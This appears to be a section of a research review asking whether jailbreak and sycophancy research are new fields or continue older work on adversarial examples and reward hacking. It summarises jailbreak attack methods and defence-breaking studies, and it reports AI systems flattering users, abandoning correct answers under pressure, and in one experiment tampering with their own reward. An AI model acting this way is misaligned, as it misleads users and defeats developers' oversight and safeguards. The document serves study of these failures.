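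Reading 20 papers is worthwhile because the most similar paper is often not the relevant one. Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, collected 197 cases in which a peer reviewer disputed a paper's novelty by naming an earlier work. When the available papers were ranked by similarity, the named work had a median rank of 8. A measure based only on the nearest paper detected it in just 25 per cent of cases. Reading the nearest 20 would find it more than half the time but still miss many precedents.

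The same benchmark shows that embeddings often miss overlap spread across several papers. Liu and Zhai added material to a collection of earlier papers and checked whether each measure then rated the target paper as less novel. The two best embedding measures lowered their rating at least 97 per cent of the time when the added material was an exact copy or a paraphrase. When the researchers scattered a quarter of the paper's claims across different earlier papers, the measures responded correctly 66 and 53 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. These measures could therefore rate a subfield as new when it repackages ideas from many sources. The tests used collections of one or two thousand papers on a single AI task. A predecessor in another discipline, with its own vocabulary, would probably be harder to find.

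Language models can help by comparing papers claim by claim. In Liu and Zhai's tests, a system called OpenNovelty traced 76 to 78 per cent of scattered claims to their sources and raised no false alarms on 99 unaltered cases. Its output is easy to check because it cites the earlier work. Overall novelty scores are less trustworthy. *NoveltyScope* (2026) describes a tool that retrieves related papers, compares their tasks and contributions with the target paper's, and assigns one of five novelty levels. The tool's lowest average error was 1.16 levels.

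Anajama (2026), in *Science Policy Research Unit joint metascience project*, reports on a later contest that tested how well automated scores match human opinion. More than 41,000 experts rated 37,480 recent papers, and 30 teams tried to predict the ratings. The winning AI system reads a paper's full text and its references. This improves on counting journal pairs, but agreement with experts is the wrong target for detecting relabelling, because experts who don't know the older literature will rate a repeated idea as new.

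A system can agree with experts about novelty without using earlier work. Liu and Zhai found one whose scores correlated at 0.69 with reviewers' ratings of technical novelty. The correlation hardly changed when they replaced the system's summary of related papers with one meant for a different paper, and it disappeared among papers the conference had accepted, so the scores seem to have reflected quality rather than novelty.

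The *Metascience Novelty Indicators Challenge* page by RAND Europe, one of the contest's organisers, lists perverse incentives among the risks of using such tools in funding decisions. Citation measures would create one, because applicants could look more original by leaving out references. Text comparison is harder to game this way, although applicants could still disguise familiar ideas with new vocabulary.

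A close match in text with older papers does not show that a subfield is old, either. Papers on prompt injection and SQL injection share many words, but the two problems need different defences. Someone still has to apply the mechanism and method tests to any older work the comparison finds.

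## Jailbreaks: a new problem or adversarial examples in words

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to do something its developers trained it to refuse, such as helping with a crime. An adversarial example, in the original sense, is an input altered slightly so that a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) gets it wrong. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) treats jailbreaks as simply adversarial examples for language models. If that is right, a decade of earlier research already covers the problem.

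The claim to test is that jailbreak research became a subfield after 2019, with adversarial examples research as the point of comparison. The claim does not cover prompt injection.

### From spam filters to chatbots

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the name "adversarial example". They took pictures that a network had labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change that would alter the label. The changes were almost invisible, averaging about 0.0065 on a scale where each pixel runs from 0 to 1. The network labelled altered pictures of several different things "ostrich". Many altered pictures also fooled other networks, including some trained on separate data.

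A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that adversarial examples arise mainly because networks behave largely linearly. A linear model multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose there are 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of plus or minus 0.1. Changing every pixel by 0.01 in the worst direction moves the total by 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the total by about 0.1.

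Researchers have also disputed when work on adversarial examples began. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, objected to dating the field from the discovery about image networks. They traced it to 2004, when researchers showed that a few wording changes could get a spam email past a filter while keeping it readable. In their view, people working on deep networks were rediscovering well-known phenomena.

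Researchers were attacking language models before the cutoff. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched automatically for short phrases that would mislead a model whatever text they accompanied. On one task, a trigger cut accuracy from 89.94 to 0.55 per cent. Others made GPT-2 produce racist text, and a trigger found on a small version of GPT-2 also worked on a larger one. Wallace and colleagues warned that anyone could use a published trigger.

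Chatbots with safety training at first seemed to resist this kind of search. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, June 2023) reported that the better of two existing methods drew toxic output from GPT-2 in up to 84 per cent of attempts, but from the safety-trained model Vicuna in only 8 per cent. The searches also failed in test cases where the researchers knew that a successful input existed, so the low figure was weak evidence that Vicuna was safe.

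A month later, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) got automated search to work in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Their method made Vicuna produce a chosen harmful text in 88 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent for the best earlier method. Some of the attacks also worked on commercial chatbots, with success rates of up to 84 per cent on OpenAI's models and 2.1 per cent on Claude. Zou and colleagues acknowledged that very similar versions of the method's elements already existed, and credited the improvement to combining them carefully.

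### The case for continuity

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, write the older problem as a search for the worst case:

δ*(x) = max d(f(x), f(x̃)), over all x̃ in C(x)

Here f is the model, x is the original input, C(x) is the set of altered inputs the attacker can use, and d measures how much the output changes. For an image classifier, C(x) might be every picture within a certain distance of the original, and d is 1 if the label changes and 0 if it doesn't. Jailbreaks fit the same formula if C(x) is the set of all texts and d measures how harmful the answer is. In both cases, an attack gives only a lower bound on δ*, because a better attack might produce a larger d.

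Defences for language models have also failed much as defences for image classifiers did. Researchers regularly broke published defences for image classifiers using variants of simple, known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) did much the same to 12 defences for language models, some against jailbreaks and some against prompt injection. The original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded against most of the 12. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. Nasr and colleagues call jailbreaks and prompt injection instances of the "exact same" problems that the field had studied for the past decade.

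Many of the same people have worked on both problems. Nicholas Carlini, who helped break defences for image classifiers in 2017, co-wrote the two 2023 papers on automated search and the 2025 study. Florian Tramèr also worked on image defences before co-writing two of those three papers.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, puts jailbreaks and adversarial examples in one field but on separate branches. According to an OECD summary, it lists evasion, which includes adversarial examples, under predictive AI, and misuse under generative AI. The technology company Cisco describes misuse in this taxonomy as an attacker's objective unique to generative AI.

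### Why safety training fails

The main argument for treating jailbreaks as a new problem is based on their cause. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two ways safety training fails.

The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe. An attacker can word a request so that refusing it would conflict with the first two aims, and the model may then give an unsafe answer.

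The second is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand requests in forms that its safety training never included. It may answer these as if it had no safety training.

Wei and colleagues used the two ideas to design attacks, which they tested along with existing ones on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. For each of 32 harmful requests taken from the developers' own safety testing, at least one attack worked on each model. At least one of the three best attacks also worked for 96 per cent of 317 further requests on GPT-4 and 99 per cent on Claude. In one control, they kept the format of an attack but reversed its instructions, and it stopped working altogether. The attack therefore depended on what the words meant, unlike an altered image, which works through changes that mean nothing to a person.

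The results also changed with scale in a way the linear account does not predict. Some disguised requests failed on GPT-3.5 Turbo because it could not understand them, while GPT-4 understood them and sometimes answered. A model can therefore acquire new weaknesses as it becomes more capable, unless its safety training covers the new abilities.

Mismatched generalisation is the less original of the two ideas, since researchers knew long before 2020 that models do badly on inputs unlike their training data. Competing objectives have no obvious counterpart in a picture classifier, which is trained to do only one thing. But the evidence for both ideas is indirect, because Wei and colleagues could not see how the companies had trained their models. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) adds some support for mismatched generalisation, using combinations of techniques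 that a model can resist individually.

Research on the internals of models makes jailbreaks look more like adversarial examples. *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) cites studies in which successful attacks weakened the internal signals linked to refusal and made the model process harmful requests more like harmless ones. On that reading, a jailbreak causes a kind of misclassification inside the network. This account describes how the failure happens, while Wei and colleagues explain why training leaves models vulnerable to it, so both could be right.

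The word "jailbreak" may also cover two different things. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) distinguishes computer-optimised strings, which often look like gibberish, from "semantic" jailbreaks, which are fluent text that works through its meaning. The strings are fragile, and changing a tenth of their characters can cut their success rate to below 1 per cent. A semantic jailbreak has no short part that a defender could remove to make it harmless. The optimised strings are more or less adversarial examples in words, while Wei and colleagues' account fits the semantic kind better. Using evidence about one kind to settle how new the other is therefore commits the jingle fallacy.

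### Unlimited inputs, unclear success and untrained attackers

People who think jailbreaks are new often point out that an attacker can write anything, whereas an adversarial image must stay close to the original. Images have this limit because a model that changes its label when a picture of a cat is replaced with a picture of a dog has made no mistake. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* that jailbreaks have no such natural limit because the harmful answer is unacceptable whatever the input.

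Gilmer, Adams and colleagues had already considered attacks without a limit in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), which lists "unconstrained input" among attackers' possible capabilities. They also criticised researchers for assuming that real attackers need to make tiny changes. For example, someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture to get past an automatic detector, because the viewers won't mind.

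In practice, removing the limit does make it harder to check whether a defence has been tested properly. Researchers used to check their tests of image defences by letting the attacker change the image without limit, which should guarantee success. If the defence still held, something was wrong with the test. Schwinn and colleagues point out that this check doesn't work for language models, because even an unlimited attack may fail without a lot of manual work.

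Success is also harder to define for jailbreaks, and here the difference from image research is larger. Early studies searched the model's answer for certain words, and later ones mostly use another language model to judge it. Rando and colleagues note that many judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even a harmless one. A defence that resembles the judge can also get a nearly perfect score without stopping the attacks that the judge misses. Human judges without expertise can't tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) concludes that the choice of evaluator affects findings about the strength of attacks and the value of defences.

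Finally, people without technical training find jailbreaks. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) cites a catalogue of attacks that ordinary users wrote without access to a model's internals. Nasr and colleagues held an online contest with more than 500 participants, who beat the defences in every scenario. By contrast, simple programs found attacks on image classifiers much better than any person could.

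But this is new only in comparison with image research. Nasr and colleagues point out that human ingenuity is the usual source of new attacks in computer security. Biggio and Roli describe spammers who misspelled suspicious words and added innocent ones to get past filters. Attacks on image classifiers were the exception in this respect, and jailbreaks are closer to the older spam problem.

### What specialists think has changed

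Rando and colleagues, who include Carlini and Tramèr, argue that language models have made adversarial problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. In the title of their paper, presented at a machine-learning conference in Seoul in 2026, they write that the field "is not making any progress" on these models. One difficulty they describe is that companies update commercial models without announcing it, so other researchers cannot repeat an experiment on the same system.

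This is compatible with the claim that the problems are exactly the same, although the two seem to conflict. Carlini and Tramèr co-wrote both papers, which describe the problem at different levels of detail. The general task is still to find the worst input and defend against it, but researchers no longer have the clear goal, the limit on inputs or the reliable automated attack that made the task manageable for images.

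Rando and colleagues also consider the objection that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial images, because a classifier has to recognise guacamole in some pictures and not in others, whereas a chatbot should never explain how to build a bomb. They reply that the same knowledge can take so many forms that "never" is hard to define or check. Another objection is that newer models are clearly harder to attack. They accept that this may be true of typical attacks but see hardly any improvement against the worst ones.

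Evidence about recent models partly supports the more optimistic view. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that, for certain kinds of request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier. The institute still found weaknesses in every system it tested.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes automated attacks on three Anthropic models, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, using 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. Fixed ways of disguising a request had almost stopped working. Most of the remaining successes came from attacks that kept adjusting to the model's replies. The newer versions were not always more robust.

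These results suggest that developers can close many of the specific gaps that mismatched generalisation leaves, but that a persistent search still finds others. This vulnerability to search has proved the hardest part of the problem to remove, and it is also the clearest similarity between jailbreaks and adversarial examples.

Fable 5 did better in another test. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed more than a hundredfold. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. The talk *State of Jailbreaks* defines a universal jailbreak as one that consistently yields accurate, harmful information over many exchanges, unlike a trick that produces one toxic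 reply, so a model can fail the first test and still pass this one.

### Verdict profile

At a useful level of detail, jailbreaks have a new object of study, a chatbot in which the same network has both a dangerous ability and the training to refuse to use it. GPT-2 had no safety training for a trigger to bypass, and a spam filter is separate from whatever it protects. At a coarser level, jailbreaks would not count as new, because Goodfellow's broader definition of adversarial examples, which Gilmer and colleagues adopted, covers any input that an attacker designs to make a model go wrong.

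The method test gives a mixed result. An expert in image classifiers who ran the best automated attacks on Vicuna in early 2023 would have wrongly concluded that it was robust, so the old methods needed changes. But Nasr and colleagues broke the 12 defences by carefully adapting existing kinds of attack. They recommend also using human attackers, a long-standing practice in computer security.

Specialised groups have formed. The speaker in *State of Jailbreaks* describes a team that had spent two years finding attacks and helping most of the leading AI companies fix them. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute, which also does other work, draws its roughly 100 staff from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Not everyone in these groups came from research on adversarial examples, but many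 leading authors did. Some newcomers seem not to have learned from the older work, since Nasr and colleagues found that most new defences are not tested against the adaptive attacks that image researchers had learned to require.

The possible harm has grown as models have become more capable. Gilmer and colleagues worried about pirated video and about attackers using voice assistants to unlock a house, while testers now worry about biological weapons. Whether this is a different kind of harm depends on how far a jailbroken model can replace the expertise an attacker lacks, which uplift trials try to measure.

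| Test | Result, December 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Object | New | General-purpose models trained to refuse requests they could carry out appeared after 2019 |
| Mechanism | Partly new | Competing objectives require a model with several aims, which a simple classifier lacks |
| Method | Adapted | Automated attacks that worked well on image classifiers can miss jailbreaks that exist |
| Practitioner | Partly new | Specialist teams exist, but many leading researchers also work on adversarial examples |
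| Stakes | Much larger, kind undecided | A jailbreak can now give an attacker help with weapons or cyberattacks |

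## Sycophancy: a new failure or a known case of reward hacking

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user, even when the user is wrong. For example, if a user doubts a correct answer, the model may apologize and give an incorrect one. Sycophancy is a kind of reward hacking if models flatter people because flattery scored well in training, although their designers wanted accurate answers. Researchers were studying reward hacking before 2020.

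The disputed claim is that sycophancy became a subfield after 2019 and was new compared with research on reward hacking. Whether this is true depends largely on what causes sycophancy. Many researchers blame human feedback, but measurements from 2026 suggest that it is only part of the cause.

### Where the two terms come from

The idea behind reward hacking is older than machine learning. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (Parris, 2026) connects it with Goodhart's law, a principle from monetary policy that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. One of Parris's examples is a hospital that sacrifices accurate diagnosis in pursuit of patient satisfaction scores. Parris traces the term "reward hacking" to a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues.

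Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give a formal version. Let r\*(x, y) be the value of answer y to prompt x by the developers' own standards, and let r̃(x, y) be the score that training uses in its place. The difference is the proxy gap:

Δ(x, y) = r\*(x, y) − r̃(x, y)

Reward hacking occurs when training shifts a model towards answers that raise r̃ while lowering r\*. The survey lists related terms, such as "reward gaming", "specification gaming" and "reward tampering", which a search for earlier work should include.

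The term "sycophant" came later, in Cotra's *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (September 2021). Cotra imagines an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it, but can't judge the candidates well. A candidate may be a "saint" who wants to help, a "schemer" with a hidden agenda, or a "sycophant" who does whatever makes the child happy in the short term. Cotra's sycophantic models pursue human approval by any means available. One puts its customers' money into Ponzi schemes because the returns look excellent, and others tamper with cameras so that everything appears to be going well.

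In Cotra's essay, a sycophant is more or less a reward hacker whose reward is human approval. The meaning of "sycophancy" narrowed when researchers began to measure the behaviour, because it is much easier to test whether a model agrees with a user than whether it would fake camera footage.

### The first measurements

In 2022 Perez and colleagues gave models prompts in which a user described their background and opinions, then asked a multiple-choice question about politics, philosophy or research on language processing. An answer counted as sycophantic if it matched the user's opinion. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2022 study found large models already agreed with users before any human feedback, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency.

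In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran the test on three recent families of open models. The finished models took the user's side in 92 to 94 per cent of their answers; a neutral model would do so in 50 per cent.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on four tasks to see whether sycophancy also occurred in realistic use.

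| Task | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Asked for comments on a text and said that they liked or disliked it | The comments became more positive or more negative to match |
| Challenge | Told the assistant that they doubted its answer and asked if it was sure | Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions |
| Suggestion | Tentatively proposed a wrong answer along with the question | Accuracy fell by up to 27%, with Llama 2 the worst affected |
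| Mimicry | Credited a famous poem to the wrong poet and asked for an analysis | The assistants often repeated the error, although they could name the right poet when asked |

They then looked for a cause in the data that developers use for RLHF. GPT-4 described 15,000 pairs of answers by 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a statistical model used these to predict which answer people had preferred. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, but the effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability of a preference by more than about 6 per cent. People also tended to prefer truthful answers.

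In another experiment, the researchers collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote answers that either corrected or convincingly supported each one. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45 per cent of the time. Human raters also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

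These raters did not hold the misconceptions and could not look anything up, so they were probably fooled by a persuasive answer rather than pleased by a flattering one. The rating is the same in either case, but a rater who is fooled wanted the truth and failed to recognise it, while one who is pleased may get exactly what they wanted.

Reinforcement learning increased some kinds of sycophancy in Claude 2. But when Sharma and colleagues sampled several answers from an earlier model and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest, two of the three kinds they measured became less common. They concluded that human preferences contribute to sycophancy but are not its only cause.

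### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Three days later it began to withdraw the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One was an extra reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI called its fuller explanation an early assessment, and outsiders can't check how much each change contributed.

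This looks like a textbook case of reward hacking, with the thumbs-up as the measure that became a target. But a more accurate measure of what users liked would not have prevented the release, because the small number of users OpenAI tried the update on seemed to like it. The warning came from a few expert testers who thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI overruled them, and none of its release tests measured sycophancy.

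### When training makes a model agree more

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically when this kind of training increases agreement with false beliefs. They start from a model that gives answer y to prompt x with probability π(y | x). An idealised version of RLHF changes that probability to

π′(y | x) = π(y | x) · e^(βr(x, y)) / Z

Here r is the reward and β is the pressure parameter, which sets how much weight training gives to reward relative to keeping the model close to its starting point. Z, the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's answers, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

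Let g be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects the belief. The main theorem is that

change in the average of g = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

where the covariance is taken over the starting model's answers. It is positive if agreeing answers tend to have higher values of e^(βr) than correcting ones. Training increases agreement in exactly those cases.

Suppose that 40 per cent of the starting model's answers agree with the user, that the reward is 1 for agreeing and 0 for correcting, and that β is 1. Each agreeing answer then has a weight of e, or about 2.718, and each correction has a weight of 1. The weighted total is 0.4 × 2.718 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.687, of which agreeing answers account for 1.087. The share of answers that agree therefore rises to 1.087 / 1.687, or about 64 per cent. Doubling the pressure raises it to 83 per cent.

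How much training increases agreement depends heavily on the starting rate. With the same rewards and β at 1, a model that agrees 2 per cent of the time before training agrees only 5 per cent of the time afterwards, because it produces few agreeing answers for training to reinforce. The rate can't rise much either if the model already agrees nearly all the time.

Strong pressure can also reverse the effect of weak pressure. Suppose that corrections always earn 1, while agreeing answers earn 0 nine times out of ten and 5 the rest of the time. Agreeing answers earn less on average, and their share falls slightly at β = 0.1, from 40 to 39 per cent. At β = 1 it rises to 79 per cent, because stronger pressure heavily favours the few agreeing answers that earn 5. A developer who checked only the average rewards would expect training to reduce sycophancy.

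Shapira and colleagues also trace the reward back to the raters. Under weak optimisation pressure and with the usual type of reward model, agreement rises if the average log-odds of raters choosing an agreeing answer over a correction are positive. Raters can favour agreement in most comparisons and still produce a learned reward that slightly favours correction. For example, if they choose an agreeing answer 60 per cent of the time against nine corrections but only 1 per cent against a tenth, the average log-odds are about −0.09.

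The results assume unlimited rating data and perfect optimisation, which no developer has. Real training could therefore produce different results, for instance if the reward model makes errors that the language model learns to exploit.

### Do real reward models favour agreement?

Shapira and colleagues took questions with known answers and added a user's mistaken belief to each. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The answers that endorsed the mistake had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts.

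They then used a reward model to choose the best of N answers from an ordinary fine-tuned model. As N grew, the chosen answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the scores had favoured agreement and less sycophantic on prompts where the scores had favoured correction. A model trained with RLHF was also more sycophantic overall than it had been before RLHF.

The best-of-N result supports the mathematics but is not very surprising, since the experiment used reward scores both to sort the prompts and to select the answers. The share of prompts on which reward models favour correction is more informative. If it is 60 to 70 per cent, training could increase or reduce sycophancy overall, depending on which questions people ask. This may be why Sharma and colleagues saw some kinds of sycophancy rise and others fall.

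### Whose preferences count as the true goal?

Wang and colleagues treat sycophancy as reward hacking of the simplest type, in which a model exaggerates a surface feature that earns high scores. They group it with verbosity, where models pad their answers because raters tend to favour longer ones. The theorem seems to support this view, because it holds for any bounded behaviour, and the proof is the same if length replaces agreement.

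But g could also stand for correct answers or politeness. Training increases either one if it is associated with higher rewards, and a developer would call that success. The theorem describes how training amplifies a trait. It can't show whether the amplification is reward hacking, which depends on whether the reward differs from the true goal.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy reflects raters' preferences themselves, not a failure to model them. Suppose that someone asks about a poor business plan, raters prefer the answer that praises it, and the reward model gives that answer a high score. The reward model has matched the raters' preference correctly, but the praise is bad for the person with the plan.

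Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on how one defines r\*. If r\* stands for what developers want, as in Wang and colleagues' formal definition, it still differs from the proxy reward, because OpenAI did not want ChatGPT to encourage bad plans, but that gap disappears if r\* stands for what people prefer. The survey describes "true human preferences" as hard to observe, which is consistent with either definition.

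If a reward model predicts its raters' preferences wrongly, collecting more ratings should help. If the raters do prefer flattery, more ratings will only make the model better at predicting that preference. Developers would then have to choose different raters, ask them a different question or correct the reward directly. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that sycophancy is worse when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answers, because that person is more likely to share any mistaken belief in the prompt.

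Correcting the reward is a familiar remedy. In the worked example, subtracting 1 from the reward for agreement brings the rate back to 40 per cent. Papadatos and Freedman showed in 2024 that penalising agreement reduces sycophancy when a reward model picks the best of several answers. Researchers have dealt with padded answers similarly, by separating length from quality in the reward. Detecting agreement reliably is the hard part, because users often only imply what they believe.

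Even the mismatch between what people like and what is good for them is an old problem. Patients at Parris's hospital, for example, may be sincerely satisfied with a wrong diagnosis. The argument from preferences makes sycophancy look new compared with programs that exploit a badly written score, but not compared with the older literature on targets in public services.

A rival theory, set out in *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026), attributes sycophancy to a flaw in the model's picture of the world. It borrows from economics the idea of an agent that acts sensibly on oversimplified beliefs. An assistant that can't tell approval from accuracy will flatter people, receive approval and take this as evidence that it was right. The theory implies that larger rewards for honesty won't steadily reduce sycophancy, because behaviour changes abruptly at certain thresholds. The researchers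 report that experiments on six model families fit these predictions. If the predictions hold up in actual training, they would be the best reason to call the mechanism new, although biased feedback is still one of the theory's two ingredients.

### Agreement before any human feedback

If human feedback alone caused sycophancy, models would not be sycophantic before they received any. The early evidence was contradictory. Perez and colleagues found sycophancy in pretrained models in 2022, and in 2023 Jerry Wei and colleagues found it in versions of Google's PaLM with at least 62 billion parameters. But when a researcher writing as nostalgebraist repeated part of the 2022 test on OpenAI's base models, the models showed little or no sycophancy.

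Yang and colleagues could look more closely because they chose three model families, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. They ran three tests on each copy. The opinion test comes from Perez and colleagues. The rebuttal test measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user argues against it. The social test measures how readily a model protects the user's self-image when giving advice. The table gives the average score across the three families, in per cent.

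| Test | After pretraining | After fine-tuning on example answers | After training on preferences | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion | 72 | 85 | 89 | 93 |
| Rebuttal | 68 | 55 | 52 | 52 |
| Social | 47 | 78 | 79 | 78 |

Most of the sycophancy was present before the developers used any preference data. Training on preferences raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest late increase came from a different stage, when OLMo 3's opinion score rose by 11.7 points during its final training, which rewards answers that a program can check.

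These results are compatible with Shapira and colleagues' theorem. In Yang and colleagues' data, the answers people preferred were on average more sycophantic than the ones they rejected, so preference training did push towards sycophancy, as expected. But SmolLM3 already agreed with the user in 92 per cent of its opinion answers before this training, and the theorem implies that a rate so close to 100 per cent can hardly rise.

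Human preferences may also have influenced the models earlier, during fine-tuning, because many of the example answers came from larger commercial models that had already been through preference training. The three model families are small (3 to 8 billion parameters), so the proportions could differ in the models most people use.

Agreement in a model that has only been pretrained needs another explanation. The most likely one is imitation, because text that makes a confident claim often repeats it. Yao and colleagues found signs of this. Mentioning one option in a multiple-choice question, without endorsing it, made models favour that option. The mention had 50% to 100% of the effect of a professor's recommendation.

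This weakens the claim that sycophancy is a case of reward hacking, but it doesn't make sycophancy new. Language models reproduced patterns from their training text long before 2020. Even if sycophancy is mostly not reward hacking, its causes could still be mostly familiar.

### One behaviour or several

The table also gives a reason to doubt that the three tests measure the same thing, because scores for a single tendency would be unlikely to move in opposite directions. Between the end of pretraining and the end of fine-tuning, all three families became more sycophantic on the opinion and social tests and less sycophantic on the rebuttal test. In SmolLM3, the opinion score rose and the rebuttal score fell during an extra stage of training before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning then raised the rebuttal score from 24.5 to 53.4 per cent.

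Yao and colleagues tested 13 models from five families on multiple-choice questions. They measured separately how far a suggestion shifted the probabilities of the answers and whether the final answer changed. The shift matters because a very confident model may keep its answer even when the suggestion has influenced it as much as a model that changed its answer.

The first behaviour is deference to a claim in the prompt. Every pretrained model deferred more to a professor than to a stranger with a record of being wrong. Later training changed the size of these effects but kept their order in 196 of 200 comparisons.

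The pattern was different for capitulation, which is giving up an answer when the user objects. When the user expressed doubt without offering a reason or an alternative, pretrained models mostly kept their answers. The released models gave up more than half of their low-confidence correct answers and between 6 and 52 per cent of their highest-confidence ones. When the user named a wrong alternative, most of the released models gave up high-confidence answers almost as often as low-confidence ones. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model that was weighing evidence would change its answer less often when its confidence was higher.

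The two studies conflict on this point. Pretrained models gave way most often in Yang and colleagues' rebuttal test but least often in Yao and colleagues' test. Differences between the tests could explain this. Yang and colleagues used a series of increasingly elaborate counterarguments, some with citations, and had another model judge the written replies, which were sometimes malformed when they came from pretrained models. Yao and colleagues used a single short objection and recorded only the letter of the chosen answer. A pretrained model might resist a short objection and still give way to a detailed argument. Nobody has yet run both tests on the same models.

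*Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) compares three proposed modes of sycophancy in 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier reading the models' outputs identified the mode only 57.8 per cent of the time, but the modes were perfectly separable in the models' internal activity from the fourteenth layer onwards. Part of that separation may reflect differences between the situations. The modes also relied on different attention circuits, which is better evidence that they are distinct.

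Social sycophancy is the furthest from the original meaning because it may involve no false belief. Yang and colleagues used a test from Cheng and colleagues, which draws on requests for advice and on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. A model scores as sycophantic if it offers emotional validation, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's framing of the problem. Some of this is ordinary tact, so the scores mean little without a comparison with human advice, which the test includes.

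"Sycophancy" may therefore be an example of the jingle fallacy, in which different things are treated as the same because they share a name. If so, each should be judged separately. Deference to claims in a prompt looks like imitation. Capitulation appears during later training, but reward hacking only partly explains it, because in the Tülu 3 family it was worst after fine-tuning on examples and became milder after preference training.

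### Does sycophancy lead to other kinds of reward hacking?

If a model that learns to flatter people also becomes more likely to cheat in other ways, that would suggest a common mechanism. Denison and colleagues examined this in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). According to Wang and colleagues, Denison's team trained assistants in a series of environments that were progressively easier to exploit, with exploits ranging from simple ways of gaming a task to interfering with the reward itself. Success at the easier exploits made the later ones more likely. In some cases, a model tampered with its reward without having been trained to do so.

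This fits Cotra's picture, in which the same pursuit of approval leads to both flattery and faked camera footage. But the experiment rewarded exploitation at every stage, so we can't conclude from it that a chatbot's everyday sycophancy leads to tampering. Emergent misalignment also shows that one behaviour can spread to another without a shared cause in the reward. The result is moderate evidence that sycophancy can be a form of reward hacking, but no evidence that it always is.

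### Verdict profile

| Test | Result, December 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Object | New for capitulation, undecided for deference | Assistants that can defend an answer appeared after 2019, but older models may already have deferred to claims in a prompt |
| Mechanism | Mostly known | Biased rewards and imitation are both old explanations, though the cause of capitulation is still unclear |
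| Method | Adapted | Tests without a correct answer need techniques that reward hacking research lacked |
| Practitioner | Partly new | There are many specialised tests, but leading researchers also work on other failures |
| Stakes | Much larger, arguably different in kind | Hundreds of millions of people use assistants, and those who are misled may be pleased with the result |

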